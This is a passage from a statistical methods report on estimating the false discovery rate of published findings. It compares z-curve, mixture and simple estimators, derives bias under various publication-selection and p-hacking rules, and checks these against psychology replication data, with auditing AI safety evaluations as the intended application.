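| Rounded to three decimals | 0.12 | +0.09 | 0.21 | +0.02 |
| A fifth rounded to two decimals | 0.10 | +0.07 | 0.13 | +0.04 |
| As above, and a fifth given only as below 0.05, 0.01 or 0.001 | 0.11 | −0.05 | 0.17 | −0.03 |

Z-curve had the smaller error throughout. It is biased upward by design because it estimates the maximum FDR. The mixture model is meant to estimate the FDR itself, so its bias of 17 points with exact p-values is harder to justify. Schimmack and Bartoš argue that a single beta curve may not capture tests that differ widely in power. The mixture model also did poorly with p-values rounded to three decimals, partly because the software could handle rounding only to two.

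The last row matters most to an auditor, because a maximum that is too low gives false reassurance. Both methods underestimated the FDR there when the true value was above 40%. Schimmack and Bartoš suggest leaving out p-values that authors report only as an upper limit, but this is safe only if reporting them that way is unrelated to the size of the p-value.

The comparison is a limited guide to small audits. Z-curve's developers designed the comparison and left out the simple estimator, and 10,000 significant results is far more than anyone is likely to collect from AI safety evaluations. The reported errors are averages over all true FDRs from 0 to 100%, but z-curve overstated the FDR most, by up to 20 points, when the true value was low, and most estimates from real literatures are low.

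### Estimates from medicine and psychology

Jager and Leek collected 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of five major medical journals published between 2000 and 2010. They estimated that 14% of the significant findings were false, with a standard error of one percentage point. Estimates for individual journals ranged from 11% for the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *American Journal of Epidemiology* to 19% for *The Lancet*. Hall and Hendricks applied the same method to 94 journals from 2011 to 2015 and estimated an average of 26% for cancer journals and 19% for general medicine journals, after adjusting for how often other papers cited each journal.

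Schimmack and Bartoš repeated the exercise on abstracts of clinical trials published since 2000. Z-curve estimated a discovery rate of 30% and a maximum FDR of 13% (95% interval 8% to 21%). (The worked conversion gave 12% because it started from the rounded rate.) The mixture gave 19% on the same p-values (interval 17% to 20%). The two methods agree reasonably well on the whole collection but much less on parts of it. For *The Lancet*, z-curve gave 7% and the mixture 21%. The mixture's intervals are also probably too narrow, because they don't account for the possibility that the beta curve is wrong.

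For psychology, Schneck's *Are most published research findings false?* (2023) estimates a false discovery rate of 17.7% from 487,996 test values in 35,515 papers published between 1975 and 2017. Schimmack's *Heterogeneity in the Replicability of Psychological and Social Sciences* applies z-curve to 222 significant findings that other researchers later tried to replicate. It estimates a discovery rate of 48%, which implies that at most 6% of the findings are false. At the lower end of the discovery rate's confidence interval, 17%, that maximum rises to 26%. Johnson and colleagues (2017), who also used the results of repeat experiments, reached a much higher estimate, concluding that about half of 70 significant psychology findings were false.

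Most of these estimates fall between 6% and 26%. That is some evidence against the claim that most published findings are false, but it is weaker than it appears. Every estimate except Johnson's uses only significant p-values, so those estimates could share the same error in the assumed selection rule.

### The objections of 2014

Six commentaries accompanied the journal version of Jager and Leek's paper in 2014. Chen and colleagues summarize the objections and try to answer them with a new method, which they apply to 326,060 z-scores from medical abstracts.

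Benjamini and Hechtlinger showed that Jager and Leek's estimate depends heavily on how p-values of exactly 0.05 are handled. Jager and Leek kept only p-values below 0.05, and including those equal to 0.05 raised the estimate from 14% to 20%. Papers often report exactly 0.05, and these values fall at the end of the histogram that every method treats as mostly false findings. The simple estimator is just as sensitive. Adding ten results at 0.05 to the 200 in the example raises its estimate from 28% to 36%. Chen and colleagues keep only z-scores of 2.1 or more, which correspond to p-values below about 0.036, in the hope of avoiding results that researchers nudged across the threshold. This excludes the values at 0.05 but also discards some other data, and it does not settle whether 14% or 20% was right. An auditor can at least run the estimate with and without the values at 0.05.

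The same commentators gave the example of a researcher who computes 20 z-scores and reports only the largest. The selection rule fails altogether in this case, because larger z-scores are more likely to be published even among the significant ones. Chen and colleagues concede that the rule is a strong assumption and defend it mainly as established practice.

Goodman and Ioannidis both objected that abstracts do not represent science as a whole. Authors put their most striking results there. Benjamini and Hechtlinger added that collecting only p-values misses the many papers that report confidence intervals instead. Schimmack and Bartoš responded by restricting their search to clinical trials and converting confidence intervals when an abstract gave no p-value. Chen and colleagues instead limit their claim to effects that could have appeared in an abstract. Neither approach covers the results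 in the rest of each paper.

Goodman also pointed out that p-values from the same abstract are often correlated and that some do not concern the main finding. Both later teams drew one result at random from each abstract, which removes the correlation but may still pick a minor result. An auditor of safety evaluations should choose the main comparison in advance, which deals with both problems.

Ioannidis questioned whether the p-values of true findings follow a beta distribution. One way to address this is to use z-curve's seven components, which allow for a mixture of strong and weak tests. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis under three sets of assumptions about the true effects. Significant results were between 13 and 19 times as likely as non-significant ones to appear in an abstract under the strictest set, and between 7 and 25 times as likely under the loosest. Even with hundreds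 of thousands of results, much of the precision came from the assumed shape of the distribution.

Gelman and O'Rourke considered it a mistake to define a false discovery as an effect of exactly zero. They would rather know how often published effects have the wrong sign or an exaggerated size. Estimating a maximum false discovery rate avoids the need to separate zero effects from nearly zero ones, but it still counts errors in the same way. Chen and colleagues instead estimate what Gelman and O'Rourke asked for. For one trial of a treatment against resistant bacteria, which had a p-value of 0.03, they estimate at least a 91% probability that the true effect has the reported sign, but only a 31 to 33% probability that an exact repeat would be significant in the same direction. These are probably the better questions for comparisons between two separately trained AI models, where a difference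 of exactly zero is hard to believe.

Cox, along with Gelman and O'Rourke, objected that the reported p-values leave out some sources of uncertainty. Nobody has a statistical answer to this objection. Chen and colleagues accept the published standard errors as given and say this makes their results optimistic. An auditor has the same problem with safety evaluations that rely on a single judge model, and can fix it only by correcting the p-values before estimating anything.

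### The dispute over z-curve

*Concerns about the z-curve method* (Erik van Zwet, January 2026) heavily criticizes z-curve, using simulated collections of 100 tests in which 25 had no real effect and the other 75 had a power of 98%. On average, only one or two significant results per collection came from the null tests, and z-curve had to estimate the number of null tests from those. In 40 of 100 runs, it estimated that there were none. Its 95% confidence intervals for the discovery rate contained the true value in only 65 runs.

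Schimmack replied that literatures hardly ever look like this, since z-scores above 1.96 usually become rarer as they increase. In *Once more about the z-curve method* (2026), van Zwet then tried a mixture that meets this condition. The true discovery rate was 25%, but the estimates averaged 35%. A discovery rate of 25% implies a maximum FDR of 16%, while 35% implies a maximum of 10%. In this simulation 10% of the significant results were false, so an error of that size leaves no margin between the bound and the true FDR.

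Bartoš first accepted the example as realistic but objected after learning that each run contained only about 25 significant results. A commenter who tripled the data got intervals with close to 95% coverage, as did Schimmack with 500 significant results per run. Bartoš still added a warning to the software for collections with fewer than 300 significant results. Schimmack considers that unnecessary and would set the threshold at 50. Van Zwet answered that correct intervals matter most when data are scarce, which seems right, because a reader of a small audit has little besides the interval to rely on.

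More data will not solve every problem. Chen and colleagues, who include van Zwet, found in simulations that resampling methods like z-curve's can give intervals that are too narrow even when the assumed model is correct. They also found that z-curve's fitting algorithm often stops before reaching the best fit. By contrast, *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026) reports a large simulation in which intervals derived from z-curve's discovery rate achieved their nominal coverage, while those from a rival family of models contained the true amount of publication bias only about half the time. The simulations use different mixtures of effects, and each set of results may be correct for the mixtures it covers.

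In *What does a Z-curve analysis tell us?*, Pek, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise against using z-curve to evaluate research at all. They reviewed 37 articles containing 278 z-curve analyses. About 48% did not state whether the p-values came from the main findings, and 69% may have included p-values that were not independent. A careful auditor can avoid these user errors. The more serious problem is that, in the paper's simulations, some of z-curve's estimates did not approach the true values as the data grew.

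Schimmack and Soto (2026), in *A Response to Pek et al.'s Commentary on Z-Curve*, attribute this failure to simulations in which researchers suppress significant results with small effects. They accept that z-curve overestimates the discovery rate in that case, but they see little evidence that psychologists behave this way and note that other selection models would fail too. This defense is weaker for AI safety evaluations, where researchers may well select results by the size of the gap between two AI models.

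Adjusting analyses until p falls below 0.05 can push the estimate in the opposite direction. *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science*, a companion to the post on replicated findings, simulated researchers who had several ways to do this. The true FDR was 39%, but z-curve estimated a maximum of 100% because the adjusted results clustered just below the threshold. In a second simulation, without such adjustments, the true FDR was 50%, but z-curve estimated a maximum of 34%, with an interval from 21% to 71%. The post recommends treating the upper end of the interval as the maximum, and an auditor who uses z-curve should do the same.

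Few benchmark papers report any statistical test, so an audit of safety evaluations could easily end up with fewer than 300 significant results. With so few, the simple estimator seems the better starting point. It usually errs on the side of caution if the assumed selection rule is right, and anyone can check it by counting. Unlike the other two methods, it also has exact formulas for its error when the assumed rule is wrong.

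## How a wrong selection rule changes bias and variance

Under the p-below-0.05 rule, the simple estimator is biased upward because some true findings have p-values above the cut-off λ. A different selection rule adds a second error. The p-values of false findings are no longer spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so multiplying the count above λ by 0.05/(0.05 − λ) no longer gives the total number of false findings. The two errors often have opposite signs, so a wrong rule can make the estimate too high, too low or, by chance, about right.

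### The bias under any rule

Cao and colleagues derive the bias for an arbitrary selection rule μ(p). Their theorem uses three averages over all the tests that anyone ran, published or not:

S = E[μ(P) × 1{P ≤ 0.05}]

A = E[μ(P) × 1{λ < P ≤ 0.05}]

N = π0 × E₀[μ(P) × 1{P ≤ 0.05}]

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. E averages over all tests, and E₀ averages only over tests where the effect is absent. Up to a common factor, S is the number of published significant results, of which A have a p-value above λ and N are false.

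Suppose that evaluators publish k significant results. Each has the same probability, A/S, of lying above λ, so the expected share above λ is A/S whatever k is. The estimator multiplies that share by 0.05/(0.05 − λ). The true FDR is N/S, and subtracting it gives the bias:

Bias = [0.05/(0.05 − λ) × A − N] / S

If μ(p) is constant up to 0.05, this reduces to the formula for the p-below-0.05 rule, whose value is never negative. With other rules, N can be the larger term.

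In the earlier example of 1,000 tests, a selection ratio ρ of 0.5 left 186 published findings, 30 of them false. With λ at 0.025, 14 results lie above the cut-off, 10 false and 4 true. The estimator doubles the 14 to estimate 28 false findings. The average estimated FDR is 15%, compared with a true FDR of 16%.

The estimate is close only by luck, because two errors nearly cancel. Doubling the 10 false findings above the cut-off gives 20, but there are 30 in total, because another 20 lie below 0.025, where evaluators published everything. Doubling the 4 true findings above the cut-off wrongly adds 8.

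### A step at 0.025

Cao and colleagues call attention to this step rule, with μ(p) equal to 1 below 0.025 and to ρ between 0.025 and 0.05. Putting it into the theorem for the 1,000 tests gives these average estimates:

| ρ | True FDR | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.025 | λ = 0.045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 31% | 28% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 24% | 15% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 18% | 3% | 3% |

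The true FDR falls as ρ falls, because the results that evaluators withhold are disproportionately false. With λ at 0.025 or above, the estimate falls much faster. At a ρ of 0.1, the estimate is 3%, while the true FDR is 13%. With λ at 0.01, the estimate is too high in every row, because the count above 0.01 still includes the fully published results between 0.01 and 0.025.

For a λ of 0.025, a little algebra shows where the error changes sign. Let a be the number of false findings between 0.025 and 0.05 if evaluators published everything significant, and b the number of true ones. The estimator finds 2ρ(a + b) false findings on average, and the actual number is a + ρa. The two are equal when

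ρ = a / (a + 2b)

In the example, a is 20 and b is about 8, so the estimate is too low whenever ρ is below 0.55. Raising the null share to 90% moves that threshold to 0.74, and lowering the share to 50% moves it to 0.24. So in fields where most tested ideas don't work, which also have the highest false discovery rates, a fairly mild preference for small p-values is enough to produce an underestimate.

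An auditor should program the theorem instead of copying the paper's expanded formulas. The formula for cut-offs below 0.025 mistakenly has α^γ/2 instead of (α/2)^γ, where α is the significance level, 0.05. With a ρ of 0.5 and a λ of 0.01, the printed formula gives a bias of 32 points for the 1,000 tests, but the correct figure is 8.

It is also unclear why the step should fall at 0.025. Cao and colleagues suggest that it may reflect a mixture of one-sided and two-sided reporting, citing Moss and De Bin's *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* (2019). But Moss and De Bin use one-sided p-values. On that scale, a result below 0.025 is significant by either convention, while one between 0.025 and 0.05 is significant only to people who accept one-sided tests. In their simulations, Moss and De Bin set the publication probability to 1 below 0.025, 0.7 from 0.025 to 0.05, and 0.1 above 0.05.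 They chose these values for the simulations rather than estimating them from a literature.

An auditor who converts everything to two-sided p-values doubles all those thresholds. Moss and De Bin's first step is then at 0.05, and their value of 0.7 applies between 0.05 and 0.10, where the estimator ignores every result. A step at 0.025 on the two-sided scale needs another cause, such as reviewers who distrust a p-value of 0.04. A rule with that step is still useful for calculation, because one number describes how strongly selection favors the lower half of the significant range.

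### A smooth decline

Publication may instead become gradually less likely as p rises. Cao and colleagues represent this with the rule

μ(p) = (1 − p)^(η − 1)

An η of 1 means no selection. With an η of 10, a p-value just under 0.05 is 63% as likely to be published as one near zero, and with an η of 35 it is 17% as likely. The rule also allows some non-significant results to be published. At an η of 35, a p-value of 0.10 is about 3% as likely to be published as one near zero.

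When there is no effect, η can be interpreted as the number of independent tests from which a researcher reports only the smallest p-value. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2022) analyze this kind of reporting in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*. With K tests and no effect, the smallest p-value has density K(1 − p)^(K − 1), which is the smooth rule with η = K. An η of 35 is then equivalent to reporting the best of 35 tests. The equivalence fails for real effects, where picking the smallest of K p-values concentrates the results near zero even more than the smooth rule does.

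For false findings, the theorem's averages have simple forms:

N = π0 × (1 − 0.95^η) / η

False part of A = π0 × [(1 − λ)^η − 0.95^η] / η

For true findings, the auditor has to integrate γ × t^(γ − 1) × (1 − t)^(η − 1) numerically, from 0 to 0.05 for S and from λ to 0.05 for A, then multiply each integral by 1 − π0.

In the running example, the average estimate stays fairly close to the true FDR under the smooth rule. With λ = 0.025 and η = 10, the estimate averages 21% and the true FDR is 17%. With η = 35, the estimate averages 10% and the true FDR is 11%.

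A wrong selection rule causes far more bias when real effects are rare and tests are weak. Cao and colleagues give an extreme case with a null share of 0.93, a power of 0.233, an η of 35 and a λ of 0.045. The null share and the power come from two separate analyses of psychology. In this case, about 68% of the published significant findings are false, but the average estimate is 32%, a bias of −0.359.

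The choice of cut-off accounts for much of this. In the same case, a λ of 0.025 gives an average estimate of 48%, and a λ of 0.01 gives 69%, which is about one point too high. Under the p-below-0.05 rule, a λ of 0.045 has the smallest bias of the three and a λ of 0.01 has the largest, but this order is reversed in the extreme case.

The estimated false discovery rate (FDR) can't be negative, so its bias can't be below minus the true FDR. A wrong selection rule therefore can't make a field with few false findings look much better than it is.

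### What more data can fix

The bias formula doesn't contain the number of results, so collecting more of them changes only the variance. Cao and colleagues approximate the variance as

Variance ≈ [0.05/(0.05 − λ)]² × q₁q₂ / [n(q₁ + q₂)³]

Here n is the number of published results of any kind, q₁ is the share of them with p-values up to λ, and q₂ is the share between λ and 0.05. The expression is simpler in terms of the significant results alone. If there are m of them and a share s lies above λ, then

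Variance ≈ [0.05/(0.05 − λ)]² × s(1 − s) / m

This is the variance of an ordinary proportion multiplied by the square of the scaling factor. The scaling factor is 1.25 when λ is 0.01, 2 when λ is 0.025 and 10 when λ is 0.045, so the variance grows rapidly as λ approaches 0.05.

A higher cut-off usually lowers the upward bias but often raises the variance, as *Flexible control of the median of the false discovery proportion* (2022) notes. For a null share of 0.8, a power of 0.8 and a correct p-below-0.05 rule, the formulas give the following values in percentage points. The typical error is the root mean square error, which combines bias and standard error.

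| λ | Bias | Standard error, 100 results | Standard error, 5,000 results | Typical error, 100 results | Typical error, 5,000 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| 0.025 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 10.6 | 8.1 |
| 0.035 | 7.0 | 9.1 | 1.3 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.045 | 6.3 | 16.0 | 2.3 | 17.2 | 6.6 |

With 5,000 results, the standard error hardly matters, and a λ of 0.045 has the smallest typical error of the four values. With 100 results, it has the largest, because each result above 0.045 adds 10 percentage points to the estimated FDR. About 7% of audits that size would find no results above 0.045 and report an FDR of zero. A λ of 0.025 has the smallest typical error with 100 results, and 0.035 becomes more accurate only at a little over 200. This supports 0.025 as the default for a small audit, even before considering wrong selection rules.

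Cao and colleagues remark that with a large collection it may be reasonable to choose λ based on bias alone. That is sound if the auditor can calculate the bias, which requires knowing the selection rule. An auditor who assumes the p-below-0.05 rule will always conclude that a higher λ is better, and in the extreme case would choose 0.045. With 5,000 results, the average estimate would then be 32%, with a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 37%, when the truth is 68%. With 100 results, the interval would run from zero to about 67%, which is wide enough to make it obvious that the audit is nearly useless.

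The variance formula also assumes that results are independent, but safety evaluations that share a benchmark are not. Suppose 100 results come from 20 benchmarks, five from each. If whether a result lies above λ has a correlation of 0.3 between any two results from the same benchmark, the variance is 2.2 times as large, and the standard error at a λ of 0.025 rises from 6.9 to 10.3 points.

Dependence may also affect the bias. In the simulations of *Estimation of Proportion of Null Hypotheses Under Dependence* (2024), Storey's estimator of the null share became more biased upward as the correlation between neighboring p-values grew. That paper examined methods that choose λ from the data, which may partly explain the result. When λ is fixed and every p-value is visible, correlation alone can't change the average number of p-values above λ.

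### An upper bound that needs no model of the real effects

The bias formula requires the null share and the power, and an auditor knows neither. A simpler form of the theorem, which Cao and colleagues don't state, separates what depends on the selection rule from what depends on the real effects.

Imagine applying the estimator to the published false findings alone, and call its expected value r0. Let r1 be its expected value among the published true findings alone. The estimator is an average in which each result above λ contributes 0.05/(0.05 − λ) and every other result contributes nothing. Its expected value over the whole collection is therefore a weighted average of r0 and r1:

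Expected estimate = FDR × r0 + (1 − FDR) × r1

Subtracting the FDR gives the bias as the difference between the two errors:

Bias = (1 − FDR) × r1 − FDR × (1 − r0)

The first term comes from true findings above the cut-off, and the second arises because false findings are less common there than the estimator assumes. When the p-below-0.05 rule is correct, r0 is 1 and the second term is zero. In the extreme case, r0 is 0.40 and r1 is 0.15, so the average estimate is 0.68 × 0.40 + 0.32 × 0.15 = 32%.

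Since r1 can't be negative, dropping it leaves an upper bound:

FDR ≤ Expected estimate / r0

This holds whether the real effects are strong, weak or a mixture, and their p-values need not follow the curve t^γ. The auditor needs only r0, which depends on the selection rule and λ, provided that p-values are uniform when there is no effect.

For the step rule, r0 takes one line to work out. Before selection, equal numbers of significant false findings lie on either side of 0.025. Selection changes that balance to 1 below for every ρ above, so the share above 0.025 is ρ/(1 + ρ), and doubling it gives

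r0 = 2ρ / (1 + ρ)

The same value holds for any λ above 0.025, because the false findings remain evenly distributed within the upper half of the range. For the smooth rule, r0 is the scaling factor times [(1 − λ)^η − 0.95^η] / (1 − 0.95^η). Some values:

| Selection rule | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.025 | λ = 0.045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step, ρ = 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Step, ρ = 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
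| Smooth, η = 10 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Smooth, η = 35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Suppose an audit with λ = 0.025 produces an estimate of 28%. Ignoring sampling error, the FDR is at most 28% under the p-below-0.05 rule, 42% if ρ is 0.5, and 70% if ρ is 0.25. Once ρ drops to about 0.16, the bound reaches 100% and is uninformative.

The bound is loose when many true findings lie above the cut-off, as they do at low power. In the extreme case, the bound is 80% when the true FDR is 68%. A higher λ usually tightens it because fewer true findings lie above the cut-off, but the estimate then uses fewer results. Dividing by r0 also multiplies the standard error by 1/r0, so if an auditor assumes a ρ of 0.25, the maximum has two and a half times the standard error of the original estimate.

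The bound applies to the expected estimate, but an audit produces only one estimate, so sampling error must be allowed for separately. *Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment* (Hung and Fithian, 2019) gives a method for the p-below-0.05 rule. The method finds the largest number of false findings that would still leave as few results above the cut-off as were observed at least 5% of the time. In the example with a ρ of 0.5, 14 of the 186 published results lie above 0.025. If each false finding has an even chance of lying there, as the p-below-0.05 rule implies, the collection could contain up to 39 false findings, or 21%.

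Their calculation needs only one change to fit the step rule. With a ρ of 0.5, a false finding has a one in three chance of lying above 0.025. The maximum then rises to 61 false findings, or 33%, while the true number is 30.

There is no useful lower bound on the FDR to match. If r1 were known, the auditor could calculate the FDR exactly as (Expected estimate − r1) / (r0 − r1). But r1 can be almost equal to r0, because a real effect can be so small that its p-values are almost indistinguishable from those produced when there is no effect. Hung and Fithian make the same point about their method, whose lower limit is always 0% because the data are compatible with many of the null hypotheses being slightly false.

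The form with r0 also covers distortions unrelated to publication. If standard errors are 53% too small, as Messing's corrections for judge models implied for some evaluations, r0 at a λ of 0.025 falls to 0.36 even if evaluators publish every significant result. A ρ of 0.22 would lower r0 by the same amount. An auditor who suspects both problems has to calculate r0 for both together, because selection acts on p-values that the understated standard errors have already shifted.

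No such formulas exist yet for Jager and Leek's likelihood method or for z-curve, so an auditor would have to use simulation to find the size and even the direction of the error.

### Selection outside the range, and results just under 0.05

Every average in the theorem includes only p-values up to 0.05, so S, A and N stay the same whatever fraction of their non-significant results evaluators publish.

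So the bias in this estimator comes from preferences among significant results, such as favoring p-values below 0.001 in abstracts. Leaving null results unpublished, the "file drawer" problem and the best-known form of publication bias, doesn't bias it.

Selection within the range can also favor larger p-values. P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result, and many statisticians suspect that it creates a surplus of p-values just under 0.05. Published false findings are then concentrated near the top of the range, so r0 exceeds 1 and the estimate is biased upward. Cao and colleagues exclude such rules by requiring that μ(p) never increase with p, but their derivation of the bias doesn't use that requirement. If results between 0.025 and 0.05 were twice as likely to be published as smaller ones, r0 would be 1.33. For the 1,000 tests, the estimate would average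 49%, while the true FDR would be 26%.

A surplus of p-values in a narrow range distorts the estimated false discovery rate (FDR) most when the cut-off λ is high. In the original example, adding ten results with p-values just under 0.05 raises the estimate by 8 percentage points when λ is 0.025, but from 26% to 73% when λ is 0.045. The true FDR rises only from 20% to 24%, even if all ten are false positives.

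Moss and De Bin distinguish p-hacking from publication bias by what happens after a study fails. Under publication bias, the failed study goes unpublished and someone runs a new one, with a new true effect. A p-hacker instead reworks the same study, with the same true effect, until it succeeds. Describing p-hacking as a selection rule would generally require a publication probability that depends on the true effect. μ(p) doesn't depend on it, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. The weighted average of r0 and r1 still applies, because it requires only that each published finding be either true or false, but the auditor has to work out r0 from how p-hackers produce false findings.

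The estimate depends on when the evaluator stops running comparisons. Suppose an evaluator runs up to ten independent comparisons of a remedy that has no effect. The chance that at least one is significant is 40%. If the evaluator stops at the first significant result and reports it, that result's p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.05, so r0 is 1. If the evaluator runs all ten and reports the smallest p-value, the smooth rule with an η of 10 applies, and r0 is 0.89 at a λ of 0.025. The number of false findings is the same in both cases, but the estimate is lower in the second. Similarly, in the simulations in *Big little lies*, a compendium of p-hacking strategies, the method of choosing which result to report changed the shape of the distribution of significant p-values but not their share, for a given amount of p-hacking.

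Repeated analyses of the same data are usually correlated, which changes the result again. Elliott and colleagues consider a researcher who tries a second specification only if the first fails to reach 0.05, and then reports the smaller of the two p-values. If there is no effect and the two tests are positively correlated, the density of reported p-values rises up to 0.05, because a first test that narrowly misses the threshold tends to be followed by a second that narrowly passes. For one-sided tests with a correlation of 0.75, their formula gives an r0 of about 1.07 at a λ of 0.025, so the overestimate is small.

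*When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) points out that this kind of p-hacking always produces a jump in the distribution at the critical value. The jump itself doesn't affect the estimator, which depends only on the slope below 0.05 and never compares results on the two sides of that threshold.

It is unclear how common a surplus of p-values just under 0.05 is. *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* drew on more than two million p-values mined from open-access articles and looked for a surplus by comparing the two narrow bins closest to 0.05. *Reanalyzing Head et al. (2015)* used the same data and found that the evidence for widespread p-hacking was not robust. An auditor who sees no surplus can't rule out p-hacking, because an evaluator who always reports the best of many attempts produces no surplus but still lowers the estimate.

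## Testing the bias formulas on psychology and medical data

Checking the bias formulas requires an estimate of the share of false findings that does not rely on published p-values alone. Psychology has such an estimate because researchers have repeated a large set of published experiments, and Cao and colleagues tried their formulas on those experiments. They then used p-values from *The Lancet*, which have no matching set of repeats, to show how a sensitivity analysis works.

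### One hundred repeated experiments

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications of 100 experiments from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. Each replication team chose one key result, usually from the last experiment in an article, and registered its protocol before collecting data. The original studies reported 97 of the 100 results as positive. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of their replications should have been significant, but only 35 of the 97 (36%) were.

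The other 64% of the findings were not necessarily false. Hung and Fithian consider a case in which every true effect is exactly one standard error from zero, in both the original study and the repeat. About 83% of the repeats would then fail to reach significance in the original direction, although only about 1% of the significant originals would have the wrong sign. Estimating an FDR from a replication rate therefore requires a model of the effects.

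Johnson and colleagues (2017) built a model for 73 of the experiments, those whose results convert to a correlation with a known standard error. The teams reported every repeat, so selection can't have inflated the repeats, and the gap between an original and its repeat is evidence of how much selection inflated the original. The model treats unpublished tests as missing data and estimates how many there were. It assumes that journals published every result with a p-value below 0.052 and a small fraction of the rest, estimated at about 0.6%. The threshold is slightly above 0.05 because a few of the original authors had counted values such as 0.051 as significant.

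The model's estimates were about 700 tests, a null share of 93% and a power of 75%. They imply 700 × 0.93 × 0.052 ≈ 34 false findings and 700 × 0.07 × 0.75 ≈ 37 true ones, for a false discovery rate of 47.9%. On these estimates, about 30 of the repeats should have been significant, and 28 were.

A second version of the model, in which many real effects are close to zero, gave a null share of 88.6% and an FDR of 35.0%. This FDR is less reliable because Johnson and colleagues found that the second version fitted the data badly, and because it was calculated with the first version's power of 75%. Effects close to zero would probably lower the power and so raise the FDR.

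### The original p-values alone

Cao and colleagues then applied the simple estimator to the original p-values, ignoring the repeats. The counts in the table are worked back from their estimates, assuming 70 significant results. The two corrected columns subtract the bias the formula gives for each version of the model, so they should be near 47.9% and 35.0%.

| λ | Results above λ | Estimate | Corrected, first version | Corrected, second version | Standard error, first version (points) |
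|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 32 | 49.5% | 37.0% | 33.9% | 6.4 |
| 0.010 | 25 | 44.2% | 34.6% | 32.3% | 7.3 |
| 0.012 | 15 | 28.1% | 19.2% | 17.0% | 7.7 |
| 0.015 | 9 | 18.1% | 9.8% | 7.7% | 8.2 |
| 0.025 | 5 | 13.8% | 6.9% | 5.2% | 10.3 |
| 0.035 | 1 | 4.4% | −1.6% | −3.1% | 13.8 |
| 0.045 | 0 | 0.0% | −5.4% | −6.7% | 22.7 |

Cao and colleagues say the row for 0.010 closely matches Johnson's results. It matches the second version, which fitted badly, but for the first version the corrected figure is 13 points too low, or 1.8 standard errors. At 0.025, the cut-off that otherwise looks best for a small audit, the corrected estimate is about 7% when it should be 48%.

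The paper reports a bias-corrected FDR between 37.0% and 65.1% for reasonable cut-offs, but the upper figure comes from adding the bias (49.5 + 15.6) instead of subtracting it. Subtracting the bias gives 17% to 37% for cut-offs between the median and the third quartile of the p-values.

Cao and colleagues attribute the low estimates at high cut-offs to the small number of results there. That can't be the whole explanation, because at a λ of 0.015 the corrected estimate differs from the first version's FDR by more than four standard errors.

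### A likely mix-up of one-sided and two-sided values

The p-values look wrong. According to Cao and colleagues, none of the 73 lies between 0.045 and 0.052, but Johnson and colleagues counted three between 0.050 and 0.052. Van Aert and van Assen (2017), in *Examining reproducibility in psychology*, found that six of the same 73 originals were not significant at 0.05. This fits Johnson's count of three near misses and three results that the original studies reported as null.

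The Open Science Collaboration provides a further check, since 34 of its 97 original studies with positive results had a p-value above 0.02. If at most 9 of the 70 studies in the table had p-values that high, then at least 25 of the remaining 27 must have had them too, which is hard to believe.

The counts make sense if Cao and colleagues used one-sided p-values, which are half as large, but kept the two-sided threshold. In their data 25 of 70 values (36%) exceed 0.010, and in the full collection 34 of 97 (35%) exceed 0.02. This is an inference from the counts, and the paper doesn't mention halving. Halving would explain why the estimates collapse, because it lowers the upper limit of the false findings' p-values from 0.052 to 0.026, leaving almost none for an estimator that uses values above 0.025.

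Two-sided p-values give quite different estimates. Hung and Fithian applied the same estimator to 68 original studies, nearly the same set, and found 11 with p-values between 0.025 and 0.05. Their estimate is 32%, with an upper confidence bound of 47%. The Open Science Collaboration's counts for the 93 positive original studies with p-values up to 0.05 give two more estimates. The last two columns show the bias formula's predictions from Johnson's parameters.

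| λ | Results above λ | Estimate | Predicted, first version | Predicted, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 30 of 93 | 54% | 54% | 43% |
| 0.025 | 11 of 68 | 32% | 54% | 43% |
| 0.04 | 7 of 93 | 38% | 53% | 41% |

The standard errors are roughly 8, 10 and 15 points. The second version is within about one and a half standard errors of every estimate, and the first misses only the middle estimate, by two standard errors. So the formula does better here than in the published test, although the estimate still changes a lot with λ.

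Even this agreement is weak support for the formulas. The null share and power used in the predictions come from a model fitted partly to the same original p-values, so the two sides of the comparison are not independent. The data also don't test what happens when the estimator assumes the wrong selection rule. Under Johnson's rule, every result below 0.052 is equally likely to be published, which is practically the p-below-0.05 rule that the estimator assumes. The comparison therefore checks only the upward bias caused by true findings above the cut-off, not the formulas for the step rule or the smooth rule, which an auditor needs most.

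### A benchmark from the repeats

Hung and Fithian also used the repeats alone to estimate the share of false findings. If there is no effect, a repeat is equally likely to point in either direction, so about half the repeats of false findings should point in the opposite direction from the original. Of the 68 repeats, 16 did. Doubling that gives an estimate of 32 false findings, or 47%, with an upper bound of 63%.

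This method needs no selection rule, because the teams reported every repeat. It overstates the FDR when real effects are small and the repeats are imprecise, because some repeats of real effects also point the wrong way by chance. It also counts an original as false if the effect was real in the first setting but absent in the second. Even so, the 47% is close to Johnson's 47.9%, and its difference from the 32% from the originals is within sampling error.

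The two approaches differ more for results with very small p-values:

| Original p-value below | False, estimated from originals | False, estimated from repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 11% | 39% |
| 0.005 | 7% | 36% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 27% |

A preference for small p-values among significant results would produce a gap in this direction, and so would effects that weakened between the original and the repeat. Hung and Fithian warn that the lower rows of the last column rest on too few results to support any conclusion, and 6 wrong-way repeats out of 33 is indeed little evidence.

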